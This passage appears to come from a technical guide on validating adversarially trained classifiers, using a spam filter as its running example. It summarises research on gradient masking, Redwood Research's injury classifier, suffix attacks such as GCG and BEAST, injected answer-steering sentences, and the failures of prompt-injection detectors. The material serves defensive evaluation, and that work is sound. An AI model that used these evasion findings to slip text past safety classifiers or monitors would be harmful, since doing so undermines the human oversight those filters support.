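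### Making the attack's search fail

Many text attacks use the classifier's confidence to guide their search. TextFooler, for example, uses it to rank the words to replace. If deleting any one word barely changes the confidence, the attack can't identify which words matter. This is a form of *gradient masking*, in which an attack fails because the model gives it no useful signal to search with, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers first described gradient masking in image classifiers.

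Temperature can produce this effect when someone applies it to a finished model. With raw scores $l_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Suppose a message's raw score for spam is 3 points higher than its score for legitimate mail, and deleting the word "prize" would cut that lead to 2. At $T=1$, the deletion lowers the probability of spam from 95.3% to 88.1%, which an attack can easily detect. At $T=0.05$, both probabilities are so close to 100% that a computer normally stores them as exactly 1. Dividing all the scores by a positive $T$ never changes which is highest, so the filter still makes the same mistakes.

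Raina and colleagues made a DeBERTa model overconfident in this way. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although its label for any given text stayed the same. They also caused overconfidence unintentionally when they used *gradient normalisation*, which rescales the gradients during training. A model trained on embedding PGD with this step had an average confidence of 99.9% on attacked texts, compared with 87.3% without it.

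To remove the masking, they rescaled the model with the temperature that gave the lowest loss on unattacked, labelled texts. They attacked the rescaled model and then tested the resulting texts on the original model. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in percent.

| Model | Attacked as it was | Attacked after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, made overconfident | 54.4 | 17.8 |
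| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| Embedding PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| Trained on DeepWordBug | 22.4 | 22.4 |

A developer who validated with TextFooler in the usual way would have found the PGD model 36 points ahead of the model trained on DeepWordBug. After recalibration, the PGD model was about 5 points behind and did no better than the ordinary model, which scored 17.8%.

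Very low confidence also disrupts the attack's search. Raina and colleagues made another model so unsure that it gave its preferred class barely more than 50%, which raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%. Simple recalibration did not fix this, but searching for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered accuracy to 22.0%. The temperature search takes longer because it reruns the attack at each temperature.

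They compared finished models, but masking could also distort the choice between checkpoints. Models often become more confident as training continues, so a late checkpoint may look more robust only because its confidence makes the attack's search harder. The provider should therefore recalibrate every checkpoint before attacking it. This takes little compute because it needs only the filter's raw scores on unattacked messages.

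A stored validation set can also help detect masking, because its examples don't depend on a search against the checkpoint under test. Raina and colleagues found that examples built against an ordinary model lowered the accuracy of one overconfident model, though less than recalibration did. If a checkpoint does much better on regenerated attacks than on stored ones, the provider should suspect masking.

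### Catastrophic overfitting on images

On images, a model can lose all its robustness within a single epoch while its score against the training attack improves. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, studied this while trying to make adversarial training faster. They replaced multi-step PGD with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

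$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

They trained on CIFAR-10, again allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 out of 255. They then tested the models with a much stronger attack, 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
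| One double-sized step from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| One step of 1.25 times $\epsilon$ from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues call the failure *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, usually develops over many epochs and appears only on held-out data.

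*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) includes a graph of one such collapse, with the same type of network and the same limit on the change. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell suddenly on the test images. At the same time, accuracy under the one-step attack rose suddenly on both the training and the test images. Together, the two papers show what a developer would have seen with each kind of validation:

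| Validation images | What the developer would have seen | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | Accuracy about 14 to 15 points higher at the end than at the early stop | The last, with 0% under PGD |
| Attacked with one step | A sudden improvement | One from after the collapse |
| Attacked with multi-step PGD | A sudden collapse | One from before it, with about 40% under PGD |

The developer could have prevented the mistake by validating with a stronger attack on only a few images. Held-out images alone would not have helped, because the one-step score rose on those too. Wong and colleagues rescued the failed runs by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it collapsed. If a model normally classifies 40% of attacked images correctly, it should get about 20 out of 50 right, so a score of zero is clearly not due to chance.

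Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because the training attack covers too little of the threat model. One full step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ or not at all, so the model never trains on changes in between. Starting from a random point produces a wider range of changes, and in their experiments this prevented the collapse if the step was not too large.

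*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) found that a random start does not reliably prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the changes smaller. Training the model to keep its gradients aligned across the allowed region worked better. This suggests that masking is involved. If the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the region, a single step will usually miss the errors, but an attack that recalculates the gradient after every small step can still find them.

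All three papers used images. The closest result on text is the Yelp experiment described earlier. Training on the fast A2T attack more than halved A2T's success rate, but the model did not improve against TextFooler, a stronger attack, though it did not collapse either.

### Resisting only one size or position

Suppose the provider trains and validates the filter on spam with a 20-token string at the end. The filter could learn to ignore the last 20 tokens of every message. It would then do well in validation but fail if a spammer put the string at the beginning or made it 40 tokens long.

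The provider can look for this weakness by changing one attack setting at a time, such as the length of the string, its position or the number of words the attack may replace. Robust accuracy should fall gradually as the attack gets stronger. If it drops sharply just past the setting used in training, the filter has probably overfit to that setting. The drop matters for choosing a checkpoint only if the threat model allows the stronger attack, so a weakness to 40 added tokens is irrelevant if spammers can't add more than 20.

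Zhu and Rao's models, for example, suddenly lost robustness when attacks went beyond the ten steps used in training. The training attacks used steps of 0.01 and allowed a total perturbation up to 1, so ten steps covered about a tenth of the permitted distance and 30 steps would cover about three tenths. If the later attacks used the same step size, the models failed well inside the limit set for training.

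### Flooding judged by two attacks

Zhu and Rao also tested directly whether a choice based on embedding attacks remains good on real text. Under PGD, flooding improved robust accuracy for all three of their training methods, so a developer who validated with PGD would have chosen flooding every time. They then attacked the models with TextFooler. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first for BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and then for DeBERTa-v3 on news articles.

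| Training method | SST-2 | SST-2 with flooding | News | News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.94 | 11.93 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.56 | 11.24 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.31 | 6.77 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

On SST-2, flooding raised FreeLB's score by 3.0 points and lowered TAVAT's by 3.3. The SST-2 percentages match whole numbers of sentences out of 872, the size of the test set. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the FreeLB difference and 1.6 for the TAVAT difference, so both differences are only about two standard errors from zero.

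That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Zhu and Rao's tables give no margins of error. In their separate test of flooding without adversarial training, accuracy under TextFooler was 7.0% with no flooding and 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1% at three increasing flooding levels. The lack of a clear pattern suggests that results can move by two or three points by chance. On different data, Raina and colleagues report a FreeLB result under TextFooler of 19.5%, plus or minus 1.7 points.

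The loss for TAVAT is a little more convincing because it appeared on both datasets. On the news articles it was 4.5 points, or about 2.4 standard errors if Zhu and Rao attacked 1,000 articles, which seems likely from the rounded percentages. The gains for FreeLB and InfoBERT on news could easily be due to chance. Zhu and Rao suggest that TAVAT itself may cause the disagreement between the two attacks, but they leave the question open.

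The gap in robust accuracy between PGD and TextFooler is much larger than any effect of flooding. Across the flooding levels tested, FreeLB's robust accuracy on SST-2 was roughly 76% to 84% under PGD and 9% to 12% under TextFooler. A developer who saw only the PGD scores would not know that TextFooler could fool the model on almost nine sentences in ten.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

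*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a Redwood Research project that used human attackers to adversarially train a classifier. The classifier checks the output of a model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The classifier must block any new sentence in which a character is injured or an existing injury gets worse. The team chose injuries arbitrarily, as a stand-in for a failure that a system must never produce.

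They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large on ordinary snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation, and then added examples from three attacks:

- In the manual attack, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as harmless.
- In the paraphrase attack, the language model GPT-3 reworded those snippets, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- In the tool-assisted attack, contractors edited existing injurious snippets with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, listing first those that lowered the injury score most.

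People labelled all the snippets. The table gives the number in each part of the data, with the share labelled injurious in brackets.

| Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 166,210 (10%) | 102,297 (5%) | 100,033 (2.4%) |
| Manual attack | 1,492 (46%) | 253 (47%) | – |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 (21%) | 1,734 (23%) | – |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 (62%) | 1,513 (67%) | 1,584 (84%) |

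The team compared four classifiers. The first trained only on ordinary snippets, and each of the others added one more attack. The team kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by removing ordinary ones to make room.

For each of the four, they trained 25 models, using five random seeds and five learning rates. Each model trained for one epoch, so they chose between complete runs rather than between epochs of one run. A validation score can mislead this choice in the same way that it can mislead early stopping in the strict sense.

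They chose the model with the lowest false negative rate on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial validation snippets. To make the comparison fair, they set each model's threshold so that filtering changed the story-writer's output by the same amount, a *KL divergence* of 0.5. For a single prompt, this means the filter accepts about 61% of the proposed sentences ($e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$). Spam filters can be compared fairly in a similar way, by setting each one to block the same share of legitimate mail.

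Assuming every validation snippet counted equally, about a quarter of the injurious ones were adversarial. These all came from the same three attacks as the training data. Model selection could therefore show which model best resisted those attacks, but not whether any model resisted a different kind.

After training the final classifiers, the team also discovered that a bug had put 15 tool-assisted rewrites of validation snippets into the training data. They did not retrain the classifiers. Fixing the validation data did not change which settings they selected, and the leak did not affect the test set. The leaked rewrites were only about 1% of the validation rewrites, so the leak matters much less than using the same attacks for training and validation.

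### Twice as long to find a failure

For the final test, contractors used the rewriting tool against all four classifiers. The team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier for the day without revealing which one. The contractors worked on new snippets, and other people checked whether the results were injurious.

The average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 minutes against the last. The last classifier also blocked most of the rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones. Rewrites that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

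Performance on ordinary snippets did not measurably improve. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the story-writer's filtered output was injurious with the first classifier and 0.002% with the last, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference.

The time needed to find a failure depends heavily on the attack. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the word-suggestion feature, but only one in three and a half hours without it. The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes therefore measures how well the classifiers resist people using this tool. The last classifier had already trained on almost 5,000 of the tool's rewrites.

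While collecting training data, the team also accepted a rewrite once its injury score fell below 5%, but the finished filters blocked anything that scored above roughly 0.2%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the training examples may not have represented the failures that could get past the stricter filters.

### The team's reassessment

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, wrote later that year that the team's original announcement had been too positive. His post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), also reports two new results.

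With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labelled as harmless more than 99% of the validation rewrites from the tool-assisted attack. According to the paper, about 1,000 of these 1,513 rewrites were injurious, so the classifier recognised at most 15 injurious ones. The real filter used a far lower threshold, so fewer rewrites might have got past it, but the classifier had not learned to identify injuries with any confidence. dmz attributes this to small models that could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

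A member of the team used the rewriting tool to look for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In it, a character's eyes explode after a gentle scene in a garden, and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. Most of the contractors' examples had been much less clear. In the final test, the people checking labels disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

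According to the post, the team suspected that much of the apparent gain, a doubling of search time, came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of their attacks and becoming wary only of texts that contained them. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting rewrites with the tool. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said that the classifier had improved against the attacks it trained on, but probably not much against others.

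The team did not test this suspicion, but such a shortcut would have helped the classifier fit the training data. About 62% of the rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary snippets, so the odds of injury were about 15 times higher for a rewrite. Recognising a snippet as a rewrite would raise a score of 0.1% to about 1.5%, which is above the filter's 0.2% threshold but far below 50%. The shortcut could explain both why the contractors needed more time and why the classifier labelled nearly all the rewrites harmless at the 50% threshold. A small improvement in recognising injuries could produce the same pattern.

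One way to separate these explanations would be to have contractors edit harmless snippets with the tool without adding injuries. If the classifier blocked many more of the edited versions than the originals, it would probably be reacting to the style. The roughly 500 harmless rewrites in the validation set are a less reliable test, because many came from attempts to write borderline injuries and would be hard to classify regardless of style.

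dmz proposes collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each one. Once the classifier had learned to spot a tactic, examples that used it would no longer get through. The contractors would have to try something else, and eventually to write text that looked like ordinary stories. The post also recommends rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures they can find, since the classifier had trained mostly on borderline ones.

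The team thought that poor choices in their training process could explain the results, and they did not conclude that adversarial training can't produce a robust classifier. They also thought the project gave little evidence about what better execution might achieve on an easier task.

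## Validating on kinds of attack kept out of training

Validating on the training attacks, as the Redwood team did, can't show whether a classifier resists other attacks. Developers can test this by keeping some attack families out of training and using them to choose the checkpoint. Researchers have compared such selection methods mainly on images. On text, they have measured how far robustness to one attack carries over to another, and found that this depends heavily on how similar the two attacks are.

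### Dividing the attacks into three groups

The spam provider might divide its attacks like this:

| Use | Attack families |
|---|---|
| Training | Word swaps; strings added at the end |
| Choosing the checkpoint | Paraphrases by a language model; strings added at the beginning |
| Final test | Look-alike characters; rewrites by people |

The provider still has to split its source messages before attacking them, so that no message appears in more than one group.

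*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a similar design in medicine, reserving one environment solely for choosing the model. In some experiments, the researchers add a misleading pattern to the data, and its strength in the validation environment is between its strengths in the training and test environments. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, also uses a validation set that matches neither the training data nor the test data. This design works only if models that do well on the validation set also do well on the test set, which the developer can't check in advance.

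The filter can't learn from a family that is kept out of training. Once the provider has chosen a training length, it could train a new filter on the training and validation families together. That filter would probably be more robust, but the provider would have no unseen family left for validation, so only the final test could show whether the filter had improved.

### Three selection methods

In *domain generalisation*, researchers train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and want it to work on a source it has never seen. Photographs and cartoons of the same objects, for example, are different domains. Attack families can play the same role. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three ways to choose a model:

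- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of the data from every training domain and keeps the model that is most accurate on it. For the spam filter, this means attacking new messages with the training attacks. It assumes that future data will resemble the training data.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the domains, and tests each model on the domain it missed. The developer picks the settings with the best average and trains a final model on all the domains. This assumes that future domains come from the same population as the training domains.
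- *Test-domain validation* chooses the model using data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it to see how much better selection could get, and warn that it is not a valid way to compare methods.

When they selected on the test domain, they allowed only one evaluation per choice of settings, at the last checkpoint, and ruled out early stopping. With early stopping, a developer who saved eight checkpoints per run would evaluate each run on the test attacks eight times.

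Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained image classifiers with 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. The first version of their paper contains the full results. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains for ordinary training on the pooled data. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits.

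| Selection method | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Leave-one-domain-out did worse than the simpler training-domain method, but most of the difference came from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only two training domains in each experiment, so leaving one out means training on a single domain. *OoD-Bench* cites this loss of training data and the extra training runs as reasons for avoiding the method. A provider with only two attack families would likewise have to train on just one.

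Selecting on the test domain can also make one training method look much better than another. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% with training-domain validation, about the same as ordinary training at 52.0%. With test-domain validation, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. A developer without access to the test domain could not have obtained that advantage of almost 12 points.

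*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures this kind of leak as the difference in test accuracy between selecting on the test domain and selecting on data like the training data. It recommends using several test domains, because settings are less likely to suit all of them by chance. The spam provider's final test should likewise include more than one attack family.

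These experiments involved ordinary changes in data and no attackers. If future domains are like random draws from a population, average performance on left-out domains is a reasonable forecast of performance on future ones. But spammers keep using whatever works, so average performance on left-out attack families is likely to be too optimistic a forecast.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Suppose the provider has four attack families and wants to know how long to train. It could adapt leave-one-domain-out validation as follows:

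1. Train a filter on three of the families and save checkpoints along the way.
2. At each checkpoint, attack held-out messages with the fourth family and record the robust accuracy.
3. Repeat until every family has been the one left out.
4. Average the four scores at each training length and pick the length with the highest average.
5. Train a final filter on all four families for that length.

The results might look like this, with robust accuracy in percent:

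| Family left out | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 48 | 54 | 55 | 53 |
| Added strings | 40 | 47 | 43 | 38 |
| Paraphrases | 51 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Look-alike characters | 30 | 33 | 29 | 24 |
| Average | 42.3 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 41.8 |

The provider would train the final filter for four epochs. The whole procedure takes five training runs, and comparing three learning rates the same way would take 13.

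This procedure is for choosing a training length and doesn't test the final filter. The final run has more attacked messages per epoch than the other runs, so four epochs means more training steps. The provider could match the number of steps or the number of passes over each message, and neither is clearly right. The provider should also save several checkpoints from the final run and check them with the training attacks, in case that run behaves differently.

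Look-alike characters got past the filter far more often than the other attacks when the provider left them out of training, so training on the other three families offers little protection against them. This is a reason to include look-alike characters in the final training data. It also suggests that an unfamiliar attack could get past the filter as often.

### Choosing by the average or the worst case

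With several validation attacks, the provider needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose it has three checkpoints with these robust accuracies:

| Checkpoint | Training attack | Validation attack 1 | Validation attack 2 | Validation average | Validation worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 63% | 44% | 53.5% | 44% |
| C | 78% | 54% | 33% | 43.5% | 33% |

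The provider would choose C if it selected by results on the training attack, B if it selected by the validation average, and A if it selected by the worst case. Each choice is right in some circumstances. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for data recorded over time, lists average-domain and worst-domain validation as separate selection methods.

The average is appropriate when the provider knows roughly how often each attack will occur and the mix will not change in response to the filter. It should weight each attack by how common it is. If only the two validation attacks occur, B blocks more spam than A when attack 1 makes up more than about 43% of the total. With equal weights, B does slightly better.

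C blocks the most spam if the training attack makes up more than about 56% of the total and the other two attacks split the rest equally. The training attack might be that common for a few weeks after deployment, while spammers are still using old tools.

The worst case is the right measure when attackers can find out which attack works and switch to it. Spammers facing B would switch to attack 2, and B would catch 44% of their messages, compared with 50% for A.

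Chance affects both rules. With 200 messages per attack and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 3.5 points for the average and 5 points for attack 2. B's one-point lead on the average is well within one standard error, and A's six-point lead in the worst case is only slightly more than one. The worst case is usually noisier because it depends on the messages for a single attack.

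The worst case can also depend on an attack that doesn't matter. Suppose the provider adds a third validation attack that replaces so many characters that people can no longer read the message. Checkpoint A catches 9% of these messages, B 11% and C 14%. The worst-case rule now selects C, even though it is the weakest checkpoint against both of the attacks that spammers could profitably use.

The provider should therefore decide which attacks belong in the threat model before it sees any scores, and remove attacks that usually destroy the message or change its label. If a relevant attack defeats every checkpoint about equally, the provider can treat the checkpoints as tied in the worst case and choose among them by average score.

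### Counting a message as lost if any attack succeeds

The worst-case score measures robustness to spammers who use one attack for all their messages. A spammer who can see which messages arrive could instead try every attack on each message. To measure robustness to that strategy, the provider counts a message as caught only if the filter catches it under every attack.

Requiring a classifier to catch a message under every attack is stricter than measuring its catch rate under the most damaging one, because it may catch a message under that attack but miss it under another. Checkpoint A catches 55% of messages under attack 1 and 50% under attack 2, so it could catch anywhere from 5% to 50% under both, depending on how much its misses overlap. For checkpoint B, the range is 7% to 44%.

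If the failures are independent, A catches 27.5% under both attacks and B catches 27.7%, so A's lead in the worst case disappears. If B tends to fail on the same messages under both attacks and A fails on different ones, B is clearly the better filter against these spammers. The provider can tell which case it is in only if it runs every validation attack on the same messages and records the result for each message.

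The score can fall but not rise as the provider adds attacks. The same filter may score 28% under two attacks and 20% under six, so comparisons between checkpoints must use the same attacks and query limits.

### Transfer between suffix attacks

The value of a held-out attack depends on how much robustness to the training attacks carries over to it. If all of it carries over, checkpoints will rank in much the same order under the held-out attack as under the training attacks, and the provider will learn little. Howe and colleagues tested this by training text classifiers against GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, and then attacking them in other ways.

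Howe and colleagues found that robustness to GCG carried over well to BEAST, a token-by-token suffix attack. BEAST adds 25 tokens, compared with GCG's 10, and they ran it at a fairly weak setting. Models of every size became more robust to BEAST roughly in proportion to their robustness to GCG, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

Training on a weak attack helped less against a strong one. After training on suffixes of random tokens, GCG's success rate against the smallest models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and it fell less against larger models. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to lower a success rate close to 100%, but that larger models, against which GCG's success rate started at around 50%, need more sophisticated ones.

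They also moved the string without changing the search method. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it put the tokens at the beginning, the suffix training did not reliably make models of any size more robust. They ran this second test with only one random seed because the attack takes a lot of compute in that position.

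BEAST would therefore be a poor held-out validation attack for a provider that trains on GCG suffixes, even though it uses a different algorithm. A GCG string at the beginning of the message would be much more informative. The provider should also include a position far from the one used in training, because a large model could look robust to changes of position if only small ones were tried.

### Antares-Smaug

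In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) reserved whole families of attacks for testing. They studied Laya, an open model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options, then gives each option a probability. They applied 81 programmed edits to 566 test items. Four families, with 18 edits, were available for building defences: sentences that tell the model which option to choose, text that leaks a false answer, character noise and neutral filler. Another nine families, with 49 edits, were for testing only. The remaining 14 edits were controls that helped explain why attacks worked.

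Khan and P wrote all the families before running any experiments. They then used only the four building families to guide them in writing a filter that cleans the text before Laya reads it. Before testing the filter on the test families, they froze it and recorded a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the code. This let them show that they had not adjusted the filter to suit the results.

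But they had written the test families themselves and could not forget what was in them. To see how much this knowledge might matter, they also wrote a more general filter with the full list of families in mind, again before seeing any results. The table shows attack success rates in percent for one fine-tuned version of Laya.

| Attacks | No filter | Frozen filter | Filter written with the full list in mind |
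|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and leaked answers (building families) | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| New kinds of sentence (test families) | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| New character edits (test family) | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |

The frozen filter blocked most of the attacks it was built for and far fewer of the new ones. The informed filter did much better on the test families, although its developers knew only what kinds of attack to expect. A developer who has read the list of test attacks can lose much of the benefit of holding them out, even without running any of them. If possible, people other than the developers should write the attacks for the final test.

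### What fine-tuning on some families achieved

Khan and P also fine-tuned Laya on attacked texts. Every version trained on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were copies of existing ones, left unchanged in the control and with attacks added in the other versions. The control was needed because some of the improvement might have come from training on more examples.

For the version trained on all four building families, attack success with the new kinds of sentence fell from 33% to 3%. It fell only from 25% to 20% with what Khan and P summarise as character edits, but those figures average character edits with new neutral filler. The improvement on character edits alone was even smaller. The next table shows the control's attack success rate and the change in percentage points for four versions, each named after its extra training examples.

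| Test attacks | Control | Sentences | Character noise | Neutral filler | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of sentence | 34.3% | −30.0 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| New character edits | 34.7% | −2.2 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| New neutral filler | 17.0% | +0.4 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

Training on one kind of sentence almost completely protected the model against new kinds. Khan and P conclude that the model had learned to resist any added sentence that names an option. Training on neutral filler, which contains no instructions, also halved the success of the new sentences, perhaps because the model learned to give less weight to added text in general. A model can therefore respond in nearly the same way to families of attack that look different to the people who wrote them.

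Training on character noise, by contrast, did little against new character edits and reduced the success rate of the noise itself by only 5.8 points. Success was also defined slightly differently for the two kinds of attack. A sentence attack succeeded only if the model chose the attacker's option, while a character edit succeeded if it caused any error.

The table shows how much a selection decision depends on the validation families. A developer who validated on new sentences would see a tie between the version trained on sentences and the one trained on all four families, but validating on new neutral filler would separate them by almost eight points. Choosing by the worst case would favour the version trained on character noise, because character edits are the most damaging attack against every version and that version did best on them. However, it leads the version trained on all four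 families by less than one point, and about 30% of new sentence attacks still succeed against it, compared with about 4% against the other.

Khan and P trained each of these versions only once. When they repeated an earlier training run with a second seed, the success rates changed by 1.1 points on average, so that lead could easily be due to chance. A provider that treated the two versions as tied in the worst case would choose the one trained on all four families. The study also used only one underlying model, and language models wrote and labelled all the texts, so the exact rates may not hold for real messages.

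### Trying many strings on each text

The average success rate measures how well an attacker does when choosing a string without knowing whether it will work. Khan and P also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying several strings on each text and keeping the best one. They drew on 34 edits from the test families, leaving out those that only changed characters or added neutral filler, and counted a text as lost if any string they tried on it succeeded.

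| Version of Laya | One string | Five strings | Ten strings | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original public model | 39.6% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with frozen filter | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Trained on all four building families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |

Against the version trained on attacks, a single string succeeded on about one item in 19, but at least one of the 34 strings succeeded on more than half of the items. If each string had an independent 5.3% chance of success on every item, at least one would succeed on about 84% of items. The actual figure was lower because some items were vulnerable to many of the strings and others to almost none.

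This test counts a message as lost if any attack on the list succeeds, so it measures the most an attacker could achieve by choosing from that list. An attacker who used the model's probabilities to write new strings could do better, but Khan and P did not test that.

The provider should also keep the score for each string. For one version of Laya, success rates ranged from 27% to 45% among five strings from the same family, so a validation set with one string per family could easily miss the most damaging one. Two checkpoints with the same average could also differ greatly against an attacker who can try every string.

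### Holding out whole datasets

Texts from different sources can differ in ways unrelated to whether they are attacks. One dataset may consist of emails and another of short questions. If all the emails are harmless, a classifier can do well by recognising emails. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much this inflates the reported performance of classifiers that detect malicious prompts.

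Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The classifiers predict whether a prompt is malicious from the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing it. In ordinary cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test parts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one.

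The main measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The main model's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Testing on new prompts from the same sources did not reveal this drop, since AUC on a separate test set of such prompts was 0.997.

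Ordinary cross-validation also gave a misleading ranking of the four language models that Fomin used:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A developer relying on cross-validation would have ranked Llama last, although it was clearly better than both Qwen models on unseen datasets. Fomin chose which part of each model to read partly based on scores on the held-out datasets, so the scores in the last column may be slightly too high. This effect is probably small compared with the gaps between the columns.

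Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points when the classifier had not trained on them. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to give the right answer. These single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. A separate classifier could identify the source of a prompt with up to 96.6% accuracy. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the source, including reweighting the data, failed to eliminate the drop.

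For an adversarial validation set, the provider should hold out sources as well as attack families. If all its paraphrased spam comes from one archive and all its legitimate mail from another, a good score on unseen paraphrases may show only that the filter can tell the archives apart. Fomin points out that testing on held-out sources measures performance on new kinds of data, not resistance to attackers who adapt, so it cannot replace fresh attacks on the classifier.

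### Thresholds that do not carry over

A classifier can rank new attacks fairly well and still miss most of them because its threshold is wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three publicly released detectors of prompt injection, which is text containing hidden instructions for a language model. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text.

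The share of attacks the detectors missed, or false negative rate, ranged from 1% to 97%. They missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They did much worse on instructions that were hidden in documents and changed what the model did without containing anything harmful, missing 69%, 69% and 97% of them. Even on the dataset used to set the thresholds, they missed 53% to 84% of attacks.

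Biswas also tested a language model as a judge, asking it whether each text contained an injection. On the harmless-looking hidden instructions, its AUC was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above ordinary documents. But at the threshold set on the original dataset, it missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the ordinary documents, well below the 1% target, because it gave low scores to nearly all documents, whether or not they contained an attack.

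A developer who chose by AUC alone would have missed this. The provider should use AUC on held-out families to see whether a checkpoint can separate spam from legitimate mail, and the false negative rate at the fixed threshold to see how much spam the filter would miss. If both the AUC and the false negative rate are high, a new threshold may solve the problem. The provider can set one that allows 1% false positives using only unattacked messages of the new kind, without seeing the new attacks.

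Changing the threshold won't help a detector that can't rank attacks above ordinary documents, because it can only trade missed attacks for false alarms. One of the three released detectors had an AUC of 0.424 on the same hidden instructions, which is worse than chance, and it flagged 40% of the ordinary documents.

The false positive rate can also rise. Khan and P tested several checks for suspicious inputs, with thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on familiar tasks. On a new set of options and in other languages, the rates were between 8% and 18%. Two checkpoints with the same false positive rate in validation may therefore block very different amounts of legitimate mail later.

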